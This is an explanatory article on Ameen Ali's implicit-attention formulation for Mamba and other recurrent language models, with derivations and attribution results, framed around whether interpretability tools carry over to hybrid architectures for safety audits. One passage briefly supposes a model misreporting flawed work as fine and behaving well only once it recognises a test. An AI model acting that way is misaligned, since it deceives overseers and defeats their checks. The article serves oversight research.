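# Ameen Ali's work on implicit attention, and whether interpretability tools carry over beyond transformers

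## Who is Ameen Ali, and why would a model without attention matter for safety?

Ameen Ali is a machine-learning researcher who works on methods for explaining the outputs of neural networks. In 2024, at Tel Aviv University, he wrote two papers with Itamar Zimerman and Lior Wolf about language models without attention. Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. It produces the attention matrix, a table of weights showing how much each token of a text draws on each earlier one, and many explanation methods start from that table. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) showed that Mamba, an attention-free design from 2023, computes such a table implicitly. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) extended the result to several related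 designs. These results made explanation methods for transformers usable on models with no attention layers.

Safety researchers hope to check advanced AI systems by examining their internal workings, and they have developed most of their tools for this on transformers. If the strongest systems were built on a different architecture, some of those tools might stop working.

### How information moves between tokens

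A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Much of the network processes each vector separately. Attention is the step that passes information from one token to another. Raschka's *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* describes the result as a new representation of each token that takes its context into account.

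From each token's vector the layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one token with the key of every token up to that point, which gives a single number per pair, large where the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax turns each row of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for the token is the average of the values under those weights. In symbols,

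$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key and the softmax term is the attention matrix. In the sentence "Maria gave Tom the keys because he had lost his", the row for "he" might put most of its weight on "Tom". A transformer layer runs several such heads in parallel, each with its own matrix.

Long texts are a problem for attention because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Each head in each layer has to process about half a million pairs for a text of 1,000 tokens, and about half a trillion for a text of a million. While it generates text, the model must also hold the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, and this store grows with each new token.

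A linear RNN (recurrent neural network) avoids both costs. It carries a state $h$ of fixed size from token to token and updates it as it goes:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at token $t$ and $y_t$ is the output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ what the new token adds, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. The state has a fixed size, so the work per token stays constant as the text gets longer. State-space models (SSMs) are one family of such networks. In earlier SSMs, $A$, $B$ and $C$ were the same at every token. Mamba computes them from the input, so the current token controls what stays in the state. Ali and colleagues say Mamba generates text five times as fast as a transformer. They also use the linearity of the update to write every output as a weighted sum of earlier inputs.

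Linear attention, a close relative, keeps its state as a matrix and adds to it a record of each new key and value. It cannot remove old records, as *HydraHead* (2026) explains, so old associations pile up and interfere with one another over long texts. Gated DeltaNet, now the recurrent layer in several large models, has a gate that shrinks old content and a "delta rule" that corrects what the state already holds under a key instead of adding a second entry. The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses a variant in Kimi K3, a model from July 2026. Each head's state in that model is a 128-by-128 matrix, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary attention head of that width would store 256 numbers per token, so the matrix takes up as much space as 64 tokens, however long the text is.

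A model with a fixed-size state cannot store everything it reads, which hurts its recall. In a blog post on Gated DeltaNet, Chugh compares models with 1.3 billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. On tests of recalling particular items from a text, a transformer averaged 37.0 and a pure Gated DeltaNet model 30.6, even though the Gated DeltaNet model was better at predicting ordinary text. A hybrid model, which combines recurrent layers with attention, reached 40.1 with an attention window of about 2,000 tokens. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives the usual reason for combining the two, which is that attention retrieves specific items accurately while recurrence keeps track of a situation as it changes.

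Transformers and most recurrent models share a residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. A Mamba block adds its result to its own input, just as a transformer layer does. A tool that works on the residual stream therefore has something to work on in both kinds of model, unlike a tool that needs an attention matrix. But the residual stream is changing too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a mechanism by which layers retrieve selected results from earlier layers, instead of the usual uniform sum of all of them.

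### What safety researchers want from interpretability

Ali's two papers on Mamba and its relatives mainly concern attribution. An attribution method gives each input token or image patch a score for how much it contributed to an output. If a model rejected a loan application, an attribution map might show that the applicant's postcode contributed most, but not how the network got from the postcode to the rejection. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain that process by working out which parts of the network hold which information and what later parts do with it.

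In Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov*, the interpretability researcher describes the field's aim broadly, as opening the black box in order to control AI models and make them more robust and efficient. Safety researchers have narrower and harder uses in mind. They would like to find knowledge that a model has but does not report. For example, a coding system may detect a flaw in its own work but report that the work is fine. Its answers would not reveal that knowledge, but its internal activity might. Safety researchers would also like to check why a model acted as it did, because a model that behaves well after recognising a test looks, from outside, exactly like one that would behave well anywhere. Attribution can help, for instance by showing that a decision depended on a phrase that revealed the test, but most of these questions require some account of the mechanism.

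A tool that depends on one architecture is a poor basis for checks like these. A purely recurrent model has no attention matrix for an attention-based tool to read, so anyone using the tool would notice the problem at once. The problem is harder to notice in a hybrid model, because the tool still runs on the remaining attention layers and returns a plausible picture of part of the model. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), a mechanistic study of hybrid language models, found that the attention layers look up information from earlier in the text, but the linear recurrent layers help build the query that determines what they look for. The finding held for both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba. In larger models, several blocks contributed to building the query. An auditor who examined only the attention maps would see where each lookup landed but miss much of the reason for it.

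### Ali's research path

The first paper listed on Ameen Ali's page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is about attribution. Written with Shir Gur and Wolf, it appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021 and presented a way to visualise what drives a neural network's output. Ali then used explanations to guide the detection of COVID-19 in CT scans. In 2022, he and Wolf published *XAI for Transformers* at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, with a Berlin group that included Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller. The paper is about conservative propagation methods, which pass "relevance" backwards from a model's output to its input, layer by layer, while keeping the total the same. The softmax in attention and the normalisation steps in a transformer break this conservation. The 2022 method treats both as constants, so relevance passes only through the values. With constant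 attention weights, an attention layer is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the later work on Mamba looks for the same kind of sum in a layer that has no explicit attention weights.

The two papers on implicit attention followed in March and May 2024 and appeared at the ACL and ICLR conferences in 2025. Ali and Zimerman contributed equally to both. Since then Ali has turned to studying the internals of language models. With Wolf and Ivan Titov, he has studied neurons whose removal improves a model's performance, including some that lead it to copy answers from the examples in a prompt. Their method works on state-space models as well as transformers, according to the abstract on the ACL Anthology's author page, *Ameen Ali Ali*. A preprint from November 2025 is about hallucinations in models that combine vision and language.

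The two implicit-attention papers give practical motives. Ali and colleagues warn that without interpretability methods, Mamba models could be hard to debug and could be kept out of socially sensitive fields that require explanations. Zimerman and colleagues hope that their techniques will help others to "understand, explore, and manage aspects of robustness, bias, fairness, and safety". They list safety last and don't connect it to any argument about advanced AI. A general web search on Ali finds lists of papers but no public statement about AI risk.

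### Are these architectures reaching the frontier?

When Ali's first Mamba paper appeared, the main reason to worry about non-transformer models was what they might become. By late 2026, very large ones exist, and nearly all of these are hybrids.

Alibaba's Qwen series shows how quickly this happened. Its first model with Gated DeltaNet, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next of 2025, did worse than a much smaller Qwen transformer, but it was trained on less than half as much text. Marie (2026) writes in *Qwen3.5* that this left open whether the approach could scale. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.5, which uses the approach at 397 billion parameters. Cumulus' *Day-0 Support for the Qwen3.5 Family* reports, from the configuration file of one Qwen3.5 model, that 48 of its 64 layers use linear attention and 16 use full attention. The later Qwen3.8-27B keeps the same three-to-one ratio,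 according to MindStudio's *Qwen3.8-27B Explained*.

Nvidia and IBM have also released hybrids. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 550 billion parameters, and IBM markets Granite 4.0 to businesses as a family of hybrid models.

Kimi K3 is the strongest evidence that a mostly recurrent model can come close to the frontier. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers, so about a quarter of the layers still use attention. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the card lists a score of 93.5%, against 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, without tools, K3 scored 43.5%, against 53.3% for Fable 5 and 44.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI acknowledges that K3 trails both models overall and that users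 will notice the gap. These scores don't show that recurrence causes the gap, because the three models differ in many other ways. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Kimi Linear*, which introduced the recurrent layer that K3 uses. They report that a hybrid built on this layer beat full attention under matched conditions on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. They were testing their own design, but Moonshot then relied on the result when building its largest model.

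Other developers have kept attention in every layer. Marin 535B, a model from an open research project, finished its main training run on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens. Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the model saves computation by limiting each token to a window of 2,048 tokens in three layers for every one with attention over the whole text. Google's open Gemma 4 26B has a similar pattern, with 25 windowed layers and five global ones (Raschka, *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*). The 400-billion-parameter model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) is also a transformer with windowed layers. All of these models still compute attention matrices in every layer, which attention-based tools can read. Marin also contains short convolutions, which blend each token with its nearest neighbours, so some information moves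 between tokens without attention.

Dial made this choice more to limit risk than because of any finding against recurrence. The project had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips from mid-July and a deadline in December. Two earlier runs with a similar design had gone smoothly, and that evidence would not have applied to a very different design. Dial also wanted a model similar enough to those in the literature that published lessons about reinforcement learning would still apply. Those are good reasons for a team making its first big jump in scale, but they will matter less to a company that has already trained large hybrids.

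Much less is public about the leading closed models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the Gemini 2.5 models as mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token passes through only some of the network. That description leaves out the details of how their attention works. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, gave OpenAI, Google and xAI no points for information about the model itself. The indicator combines architecture with size and other basic facts, so a company can reveal a little about its architecture and still score zero. The deeplearning.ai article *Behold Mythos!* lists the architecture of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, as undisclosed. Some of the strongest systems in use may already be hybrids, and outside researchers have no public way to find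 out.

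## How can a Mamba layer be rewritten as attention?

The recurrent core of a Mamba block, the S6 layer, handles each channel (each number in a token's vector) separately. For one channel, the input at token $t$ is a single number $x_t$ and the state $h_t$ is a short list of $N$ numbers. The update has the linear form described above:

$$h_t=\bar A_t h_{t-1}+\bar B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t$$

The layer recomputes $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ at each token. It derives a step size $\Delta_t$ from the token, then sets $\bar A_t=\exp(\Delta_t A)$ and $\bar B_t=\Delta_t B_t$, where $A$ is learned and negative. A large step pushes $\bar A_t$ towards zero, which clears the state, and increases $\bar B_t$, which adds more of the new token to it. A tiny step leaves the state almost unchanged.

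### Unrolling the recurrence

Ali and colleagues start from an empty state and substitute each update into the next. After one token the state is $\bar B_1x_1$. After two it is $\bar A_2\bar B_1x_1+\bar B_2x_2$, and the third update multiplies both of those terms by $\bar A_3$ before adding its own. Every output is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}\,x_j,\qquad \alpha_{i,j}=C_i\,(\bar A_i\cdots\bar A_{j+1})\,\bar B_j$$

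In matrix form this is $y=\alpha x$, where $\alpha$ is the layer's implicit attention matrix, with a row for each output token and a column for each source token. $C_i$ acts as the query because it depends on the output token $i$, and $\bar B_j$ acts as the key because it depends on the source token $j$. The product between them in the formula is the retained history, which determines how much of token $j$'s contribution remains after all the updates up to token $i$. Ordinary attention has no such term because it compares the two tokens directly, regardless of the tokens between them.

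A state of one number is enough to check this by hand. Let $\bar A_2=0.5$, $\bar A_3=0.9$, $\bar B=(1,1,2)$, $C=(1,1,1)$ and $x=(1,2,1)$. The recurrence gives $h_1=1$, then $h_2=0.5\times1+2=2.5$, then $h_3=0.9\times2.5+2=4.25$, so $y_3=4.25$. The formula for the weights gives

$$\alpha=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.45&0.9&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and the third row yields $0.45\times1+0.9\times2+2\times1=4.25$ again. The two routes agree exactly, because they do the same arithmetic in a different order.

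As $\bar A_2$ falls towards zero, the third row approaches $(0,0.9,2)$ and $y_3$ drops towards 3.8. In the limit, the second update erases the first token's contribution from this state, and no later token can recover it. The second token's weight stays at 0.9 because only the third update shrinks its contribution.

Unlike softmax outputs, these weights don't have to add up to 1, and they can be negative. The third row of the example adds up to 3.35, so a weight of 0.9 is not a 90% share. With $C_3=-1$, the whole row would change sign. When Ali and colleagues draw Mamba's matrices beside those of a transformer, they take absolute values and rescale them. The two sets of pictures look alike, but the Mamba ones don't show whether a token raised or lowered the output.

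When the state has more than one component, a weight can also be zero because the components' contributions cancel, as 0.6 and −0.6 would. Information from the source token is then still in the state, and could affect the output at a later token with a different $C$. Each entry of $\alpha$ measures the source token's contribution to only one output, so a zero entry doesn't prove that the state has lost that information.

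### Hundreds of matrices per layer

A transformer layer has one attention matrix per head, while an S6 layer has one per channel. Vision-Mamba-Tiny, a small image classifier, has 384 channels per layer, and DeiT-Tiny, a comparable transformer, has three heads. Each channel's matrix is a sum of $N$ inner matrices, one for each number in the state, because these numbers don't interact during the update. If $N$ is 16, a common choice for Mamba, a Vision-Mamba-Tiny layer has 6,144 inner matrices, compared with three attention matrices in a DeiT-Tiny layer.

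There are too many maps to inspect one by one, so Ali and colleagues average them across channels to get one map per layer. The channels' matrices follow a common pattern because they share the same $B$ and $C$ and differ only in $A$ and the step size. However, averaging lets positive weights in one channel cancel negative weights in another.

The matrices also take a lot of computation. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the 384 channels give about 190 million weights per layer, and computing them all requires the extra work that recurrence avoids. Explaining a single output needs only one row, which can be computed backwards from the last token by reusing the previous product at each step. In the example, the retained history is 1, then 0.9, then $0.9\times0.5$, with one extra multiplication each time. For a whole model with $\Lambda$ layers, $D$ channels and $L$ tokens, this reuse cuts the work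 for one row from the order of $\Lambda DL^2N$ to $\Lambda DLN$. Ali and colleagues still list the computation needed for full maps as a limitation of their method.

### From the S6 core to the whole block

A Mamba block does more than run S6. It first applies a short convolution, which blends each token with its nearest predecessors, and then an activation function. After S6, it multiplies the result by a gate computed from the same input. The matrix $\alpha$ leaves all of this out. In their follow-up, Zimerman and colleagues fold the missing steps into one larger matrix:

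$$y=Hx,\qquad H=W'\alpha ZM$$

$M$ is the convolution written as a matrix. The activation, SiLU, multiplies each number by its own sigmoid. $Z$ is a diagonal matrix of those sigmoid values, so it rescales the columns of $\alpha$. $W'$ is also diagonal and holds the gate's values, which rescale the rows. A gate value can be slightly negative, which flips the sign of everything the output token receives.

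Of these terms, the convolution most affects which tokens get the weight. If, in the example, it mixes half of each token with half of the one before and the other terms stay the same, the third row changes from $(0.45,0.9,2)$ to $(0.675,1.45,1)$. The largest weight moves from the third token to the second, because half of S6's input at position three came from the second token. A map built from $\alpha$ alone would give the most weight to the wrong token. In tests by Zimerman and colleagues, explanations lost the most accuracy when they left out the convolution, and hardly any when they left out the activation.

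$H$ still leaves out the linear layers at the start and end of the block, which mix channels but not tokens. Mamba-2 needs one more diagonal matrix on the left, for a normalisation step that follows the gate.

The same recipe covers recurrent models from other families. Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that combines recurrence with local attention, keeps one number of state per channel:

$$h_t=a_t h_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-a_t^2}\;i_t x_t$$

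Here $a_t$ and $i_t$ are gates between 0 and 1. Unrolling gives the weight $(a_i\cdots a_{j+1})\sqrt{1-a_j^2}\,i_j$, which has a history and a key but no query, so the reading token affects the result only through the outer gate. RWKV, an open-source recurrent design, is closer to softmax. In the version that Zimerman and colleagues analyze, each source token gets an exponential weight that shrinks with distance at a learned, fixed rate, and the layer divides by the total. Its core weights are therefore positive and sum to one. To keep the formula simple, they ignore RWKV's step of mixing each value with the previous token's, so the RWKV matrix is slightly less complete than the one for Mamba. An appendix adds RetNet and HGRN, two more gated recurrent designs.

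### The same matrix, derived for speed

Two months after the first version of Ali's paper, Dao and Gu (2024) published the same formula for the weights in *Transformers are SSMs*. They had created Mamba, and they wanted faster algorithms more than explanations. They wrote that RNNs and SSMs had "not previously been described in this way", though Ali and colleagues had done so for Mamba in March 2024. For the wider idea, Dao and Gu credit 2020 work on linear attention, which showed that attention without softmax can run as a recurrence.

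Their paper also describes precisely what form such a matrix can take. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the block of weights that connects the last 500 tokens to the first 500 has 250,000 entries, but everything that passes from the first half to the second must go through the $N$ numbers in the state at the midpoint. The block therefore has rank at most $N$, meaning that its rows are all combinations of the same $N$ or fewer basic patterns. Mathematicians call matrices with this property semiseparable. Softmax attention has no such limit, which is one way to explain why purely recurrent models do worse at recalling many separate items.

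Dao and Gu then simplify the layer so that all numbers in a state decay at the same rate $a_t$. The retained history becomes a plain number, and the layer takes the form

$$y=(L\circ QK^\top)V,\qquad L_{i,j}=a_i\cdots a_{j+1}$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. This is attention with the softmax removed and a mask $L$ that fades old tokens at a rate set by the text. They call the equivalence state-space duality, and it is the basis of Mamba-2, whose core layer runs two to eight times as fast as Mamba's. It also makes Mamba-2 easier to inspect, because typically 64 or 128 channels share one matrix.

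Developers use both forms. The attention-like form takes more arithmetic, but a GPU can do it in parallel, so it often makes training faster on texts of moderate length, as *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) explains. The matrix that Ali and colleagues extract for explanations is close to what developers already compute for speed.

### Gated DeltaNet

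Neither of Ali's two papers covers Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5 and, in a modified form, in Kimi K3. The unrolling works there too. The state $S_t$ is a matrix that stores values under keys:

$$S_t=g_t(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_t^\top q_t$$

The gate $g_t$ shrinks old content, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the write. The term $I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top$ removes what the state already holds under the new key. Write $G_t$ for $g_t(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)$ and substitute each step into the next, as before:

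$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}w_{i,j}\,v_j,\qquad w_{i,j}=\beta_j\,q_i^\top(G_i\cdots G_{j+1})\,k_j$$

A query times a matrix times a key is a single number, so each head has one scalar weight per pair of tokens, just as in attention. The same weight applies to every value channel because the update multiplies the state only on the key side and never mixes the value channels. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes ungated DeltaNet as many independent copies of one rule that share a key. Kimi K3's variant has a separate decay for each key channel, which makes $g_t$ a diagonal matrix, but it still multiplies the state on the key side, so the same argument applies.

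Unlike in Mamba, the retained history here depends on the keys of the tokens in between. With keys of length one, $g=1$ and $\beta=1$, a second token with the same key as the first reduces the first token's weight to zero for every later token, because the new value replaces the old one. If the two keys are instead at right angles, the first token keeps its full weight. Partial overlap can produce a negative weight. If the keys have a dot product of 0.6, the second token subtracts 0.6 of the first value under the second key. A later query whose dot product is 0.8 with the second key and 0 with the first then gives the first token's value a weight of −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48.

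Most of this has already been published. The general formula in Dao and Gu allows any matrix for $\bar A_t$, so it includes Gated DeltaNet as a special case. *TPTT* (2025) expands the ungated rule into past writes modified by later corrections. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) uses nearly the same expression to predict how editing the state changes the model's output. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports how far back the DeltaNet heads in Qwen3-Next attend on average, which requires some kind of token-to-token weights. But nobody seems to have published a test of explanation maps built from these weights, like those Zimerman and colleagues ran for Mamba and RWKV.

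Some researchers leave these layers out. *Look at Where You Think* (2026), a study of how Qwen3.5-4B finds small details in images, examines the 128 heads in the model's eight full-attention layers. It skips the other 24 layers because they compress the context into a fixed-size state. The formula above would give those layers attention maps too, but a full account would have to include their normalisation and output gate.

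### What the two theorems establish

Ali and colleagues use the matrix to prove two theorems. The more striking one is that a single S6 channel can express every function that a single attention head can, but not vice versa. Both parts of this result depend on strong simplifications.

The counterexample is a counting task. Given a string of zeros and ones, the layer must output the length of the current run of ones, so 1, 1, 0, 1 should give 1, 2, 0, 1. The proof that attention fails assumes a head that has single numbers as queries, keys and values and receives no information about position. Such a head gives the same final output for 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1, since both contain two ones and end in a one, but the correct final outputs are 2 and 1. Real transformers have wider heads and do receive information about position, so we can infer little about them from this result.

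The proof that S6 succeeds contains a slip. Both the 2024 and 2025 versions print the recurrence as $h_t=h_{t-1}+x_t$, a running total that never resets. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, it gives 1, 2, 2, 3. The correct recurrence for the proof is $h_t=x_th_{t-1}+x_t$, which returns to zero whenever the input is zero. The slip is easy to repair because the paper's setup allows the retention factor to depend on the input. But the setup also leaves out the formula $\bar A_t=\exp(\Delta_tA)$. With that formula, the factor is never exactly 0 or 1, so an actual Mamba channel of this kind could only approximate the count.

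To prove their claim that S6 can do whatever attention can, Ali and colleagues set every retention factor to one. The weights then reduce to a query times a key, which is attention without softmax. They justify dropping the softmax by saying that its purpose is to normalise values, not to add expressive power. That is a large assumption, because softmax lets a head concentrate almost all its weight on one token. In an appendix to the 2025 version, they claim more modestly that S6 is more expressive than causal linear attention and "not strictly less expressive" than softmax attention.

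The other theorem separates S6 from earlier state-space models. In S4, $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and $C$ are constants, so the weight between two tokens, $C\bar A^{\,i-j}\bar B$, depends only on their distance and is the same for every text. The later GSS and Hyena designs add a gate that rescales the output according to the input, but the mixing pattern stays fixed. S6 is the only one of these models in which the text determines how tokens mix. This follows directly from the formulas and is better supported than the claim about expressive power. Ali and colleagues hypothesize that such mixing is crucial for learning from examples in a prompt. The theorem does not show how much the weights between tokens vary from one text to another in a trained model.

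### Carried weight and the effect of a change

Because $\alpha$ depends on the text, an entry measures how much of a token the layer carried forward on this input. It does not predict the effect of changing the token, since that would also change the weights.

In the worked example, the second token contributes $0.9\times2=1.8$ to $y_3$. Suppose an auditor replaces it with a blank that writes nothing. If the weights stayed the same, $y_3$ would fall from 4.25 to 2.45. But the second token also set $\bar A_2=0.5$, which halved the first token's contribution. If the blank leaves the state intact, so that $\bar A_2=1$, then $y_3$ is $0.9\times1+2=2.9$, a fall of only 1.35. The second token therefore added 1.8 to $y_3$ directly and reduced the first token's contribution by 0.45, but its weight accounts for only the 1.8.

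If a token clears the state and writes nothing to it, its contribution is zero at every later position, even though removing it would bring back the information from earlier tokens. A heading that marks a change of subject might work like this, and it would look irrelevant on the map for that channel.

Transformers have a version of the same problem, because masking a token changes both attention weights and values. In Gated DeltaNet, the keys, queries and gates can all change too. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) run the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen tokens masked. They then trace the difference in the response's log-probability back through each operation. Where two quantities change at once, as weights and values do in attention, they split the joint effect equally. The resulting token scores add up exactly to the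 measured difference, and a negative score means the token made the response less likely.

The second run masks all the chosen tokens together, so each of these scores is a share of a joint effect, and its size depends on the rule for splitting that effect. To learn what one token did, an auditor still has to change only that token and run the model again.

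## How well do these attention maps explain a model's output?

Explaining an output means reducing thousands of implicit attention matrices to one score for each token or image patch. Ali and colleagues tested their ways of doing this mainly on Vision Mamba, an image classifier. It treats each patch of an image as a token and adds a classification token, whose final vector determines the predicted class. The map for an image therefore comes from the classification token's row of weights. Vision Mamba reads the patches in both directions, so Ali and colleagues add the matrices for the two directions.

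### From matrices to a heatmap

The simplest map, raw attention, averages the matrices over all channels and layers. After the first layer, however, each position holds information from other positions, so a large weight on one patch's position may reflect information from neighbouring patches.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed for transformers in 2020, follows this movement through the layers. For each layer $\lambda$ it averages the matrices over the $D$ channels and adds the identity matrix $I$, then multiplies the results for all $\Lambda$ layers:

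$$\tilde\alpha^{(\lambda)}=I+\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\alpha^{(\lambda,d)},\qquad \rho=\tilde\alpha^{(\Lambda)}\cdots\tilde\alpha^{(1)}$$

The identity matrix represents the residual stream, which carries each token's vector past the layer unchanged. Suppose the first layer moves information from token 1 to token 2 with a weight of 0.5, the second moves it from token 2 to token 3 with a weight of 0.4, and all other weights are zero. Rollout then gives token 1 a score of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for token 3, although neither layer connects the two directly.

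Rollout gives the same map whichever class the user asks about. In a photo of a dog beside a bicycle, it can't separate the evidence for "dog" from the evidence for "bicycle". Mamba-Attribution can, because it also uses gradients, which measure how much a small change inside the network would change the score of a chosen class. For each layer it computes

$$\tilde\beta^{(\lambda)}=I+\left(\bar G^{(\lambda)}\odot\bar\alpha^{(\lambda)}\right)^{+}$$

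where $\bar\alpha^{(\lambda)}$ is the channel average from rollout and $\bar G^{(\lambda)}$ is the gradient at the block's output, also averaged over channels. The plus sign means that negative entries become zero. The layers are then multiplied together as in rollout.

Ali and colleagues adapted this from Transformer-Attribution, a 2021 method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, with two changes. They take the gradient at the block's output, so that it reflects the gate as well as the S6 layer. They also use the implicit attention weights instead of relevance scores, because the weights gave better maps.

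### Deletion and segmentation tests

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a network's output, so researchers test maps indirectly. In a deletion test, they black out the pixels that a map ranks highest, in steps from 10% to 90% of the image, and record how often the model still classifies the image correctly. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, accuracy should fall early, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. They then repeat the test starting with the lowest-ranked pixels, where a larger area is better.

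A segmentation test compares the map with an outline of the object. Its main score, intersection over union, is the area where the map and the object overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If a map and an object each cover 100 pixels and share 60, the score is 60/140, or about 43%.

The table gives the results, in percent, for attribution maps on ImageNet photographs. Zimerman and colleagues used the same method as the first paper, but with the larger matrix that includes the convolution, activation and gate.

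| Model and matrix | Segmentation (higher is better) | Deletion, highest-ranked first (lower is better) | Deletion, lowest-ranked first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, S6 layer only (Ali and colleagues) | 54.24 | 16.62 | 39.63 |
| Mamba, whole block (Zimerman and colleagues) | 62.51 | 11.35 | 51.31 |
| Transformer | 60.63 | 15.35 | 48.09 |

With the S6 matrix alone, Mamba's attribution maps did worse than the transformer's on all three tests. One sentence in the 2025 version of the first paper says Mamba's attribution maps did better on segmentation, but the paper's results table and the text of the March 2024 preprint show the reverse. Mamba did better on segmentation with the two simpler methods, scoring 45.09 to the transformer's 36.94 with raw attention and 51.51 to 47.85 with rollout.

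Ali and colleagues warn against using such scores to rank architectures by how explainable they are. The tests can compare methods on a single model, but models may differ in how they react to the test itself. With raw attention and rollout, Mamba's accuracy fell faster than the transformer's in both deletion orders, which may mean that black patches disturb Mamba more.

Subtracting one deletion score from the other removes some of this effect. For the S6 matrix, the difference is 23.1 with rollout and 23.0 with attribution, so the gradients added nothing on this measure. For the transformer, the gradients raised the difference from 22.9 to 32.7. With the whole-block matrix, Mamba reaches 37.2 with rollout and 40.0 with attribution. Most of the improvement between the two papers therefore came from a more complete matrix.

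In the ablations by Zimerman and colleagues, removing the activation barely changes the segmentation score, from 62.51 to 62.41. Removing the gate lowers it to 55.78, and removing the convolution lowers it to 50.64. The last score is below the 53.19 they get from the S6 layer alone, so the gate and activation made the map worse when the convolution was missing. If the method is extended to a new recurrent layer, each added component may not improve the map.

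### Results on language models

For language models, both papers use ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. One test starts from a blank prompt and restores the highest-ranked tokens first. A good map should make the model confident in the right answer early, so a higher score is better. The other test removes the lowest-ranked tokens first and measures how far the output moves, so a lower score is better. (The caption in the second paper gives these directions the wrong way round.)

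| Model | Restoring tokens, first paper | Restoring tokens, second paper | Removing tokens, first paper | Removing tokens, second paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 1.3B | 0.915 | 0.934 | 1.765 | 1.588 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 0.918 | 0.939 | 1.239 | 1.082 |

The whole-block matrix also improves results here, by about 2% on the first test and 10% to 13% on the second. On the same two tests, Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data, scored 0.909 and 1.832 at 1.4B parameters and 0.920 and 1.255 at 2.8B. The papers give no score for a random ranking on ARC-Easy, so 0.934 is hard to judge. A version of the first paper's method made deliberately worse by keeping negative values still scored 0.756 on the 1.3B model.

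The maps can also help improve prompts. AMPLIFY, a prompting technique, takes the words that an explanation ranks highest in a few worked examples and adds them to the prompt. On Snarks, a test of recognising sarcasm, it raised the 1.3B model's score from 44.5% to 53.1% with the first paper's maps and to 56.2% with the second's. This shows that the maps identify helpful words, but the model may not have been relying on those words.

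### MambaLRP

The main rival method came out three months after Ali's first paper on implicit attention. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapted to Mamba the approach of Ali's 2022 paper, which passes relevance backwards while keeping its total the same. In the previous section's worked example, the three tokens contributed 0.45, 1.8 and 2 to the third output of 4.25. If the relevance of that output is 4.25, those contributions are also the tokens' shares of the relevance.

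An ordinary gradient calculation breaks the conservation rule at three points in a Mamba block. The first is the gate, which multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. If they are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient assigns 6 to each, or 12 in total. MambaLRP assigns half the output, 3, to each. It treats the sigmoid factor in the activation as a constant, and does the same for $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and $C$ in the S6 layer.

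With those three fixed, the S6 layer just multiplies its input by the implicit attention matrix, so the two rival methods rest on the same simplification. This is less surprising given that three of the four people behind MambaLRP worked with Ali and Wolf on the 2022 paper, and that MambaLRP reuses that paper's rule for normalisation layers. The S6 rule matters most in practice. Without it, MambaLRP's ImageNet score falls from 4.715 to 0.144.

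The methods differ in how they use the weights. Mamba-Attribution averages over channels first and discards negative results. MambaLRP keeps every channel separate, multiplies each weight by the value it carries, and preserves the sign. It is also faster, taking 0.43 seconds per explanation on a small language model, compared with 2.67 seconds for Mamba-Attribution.

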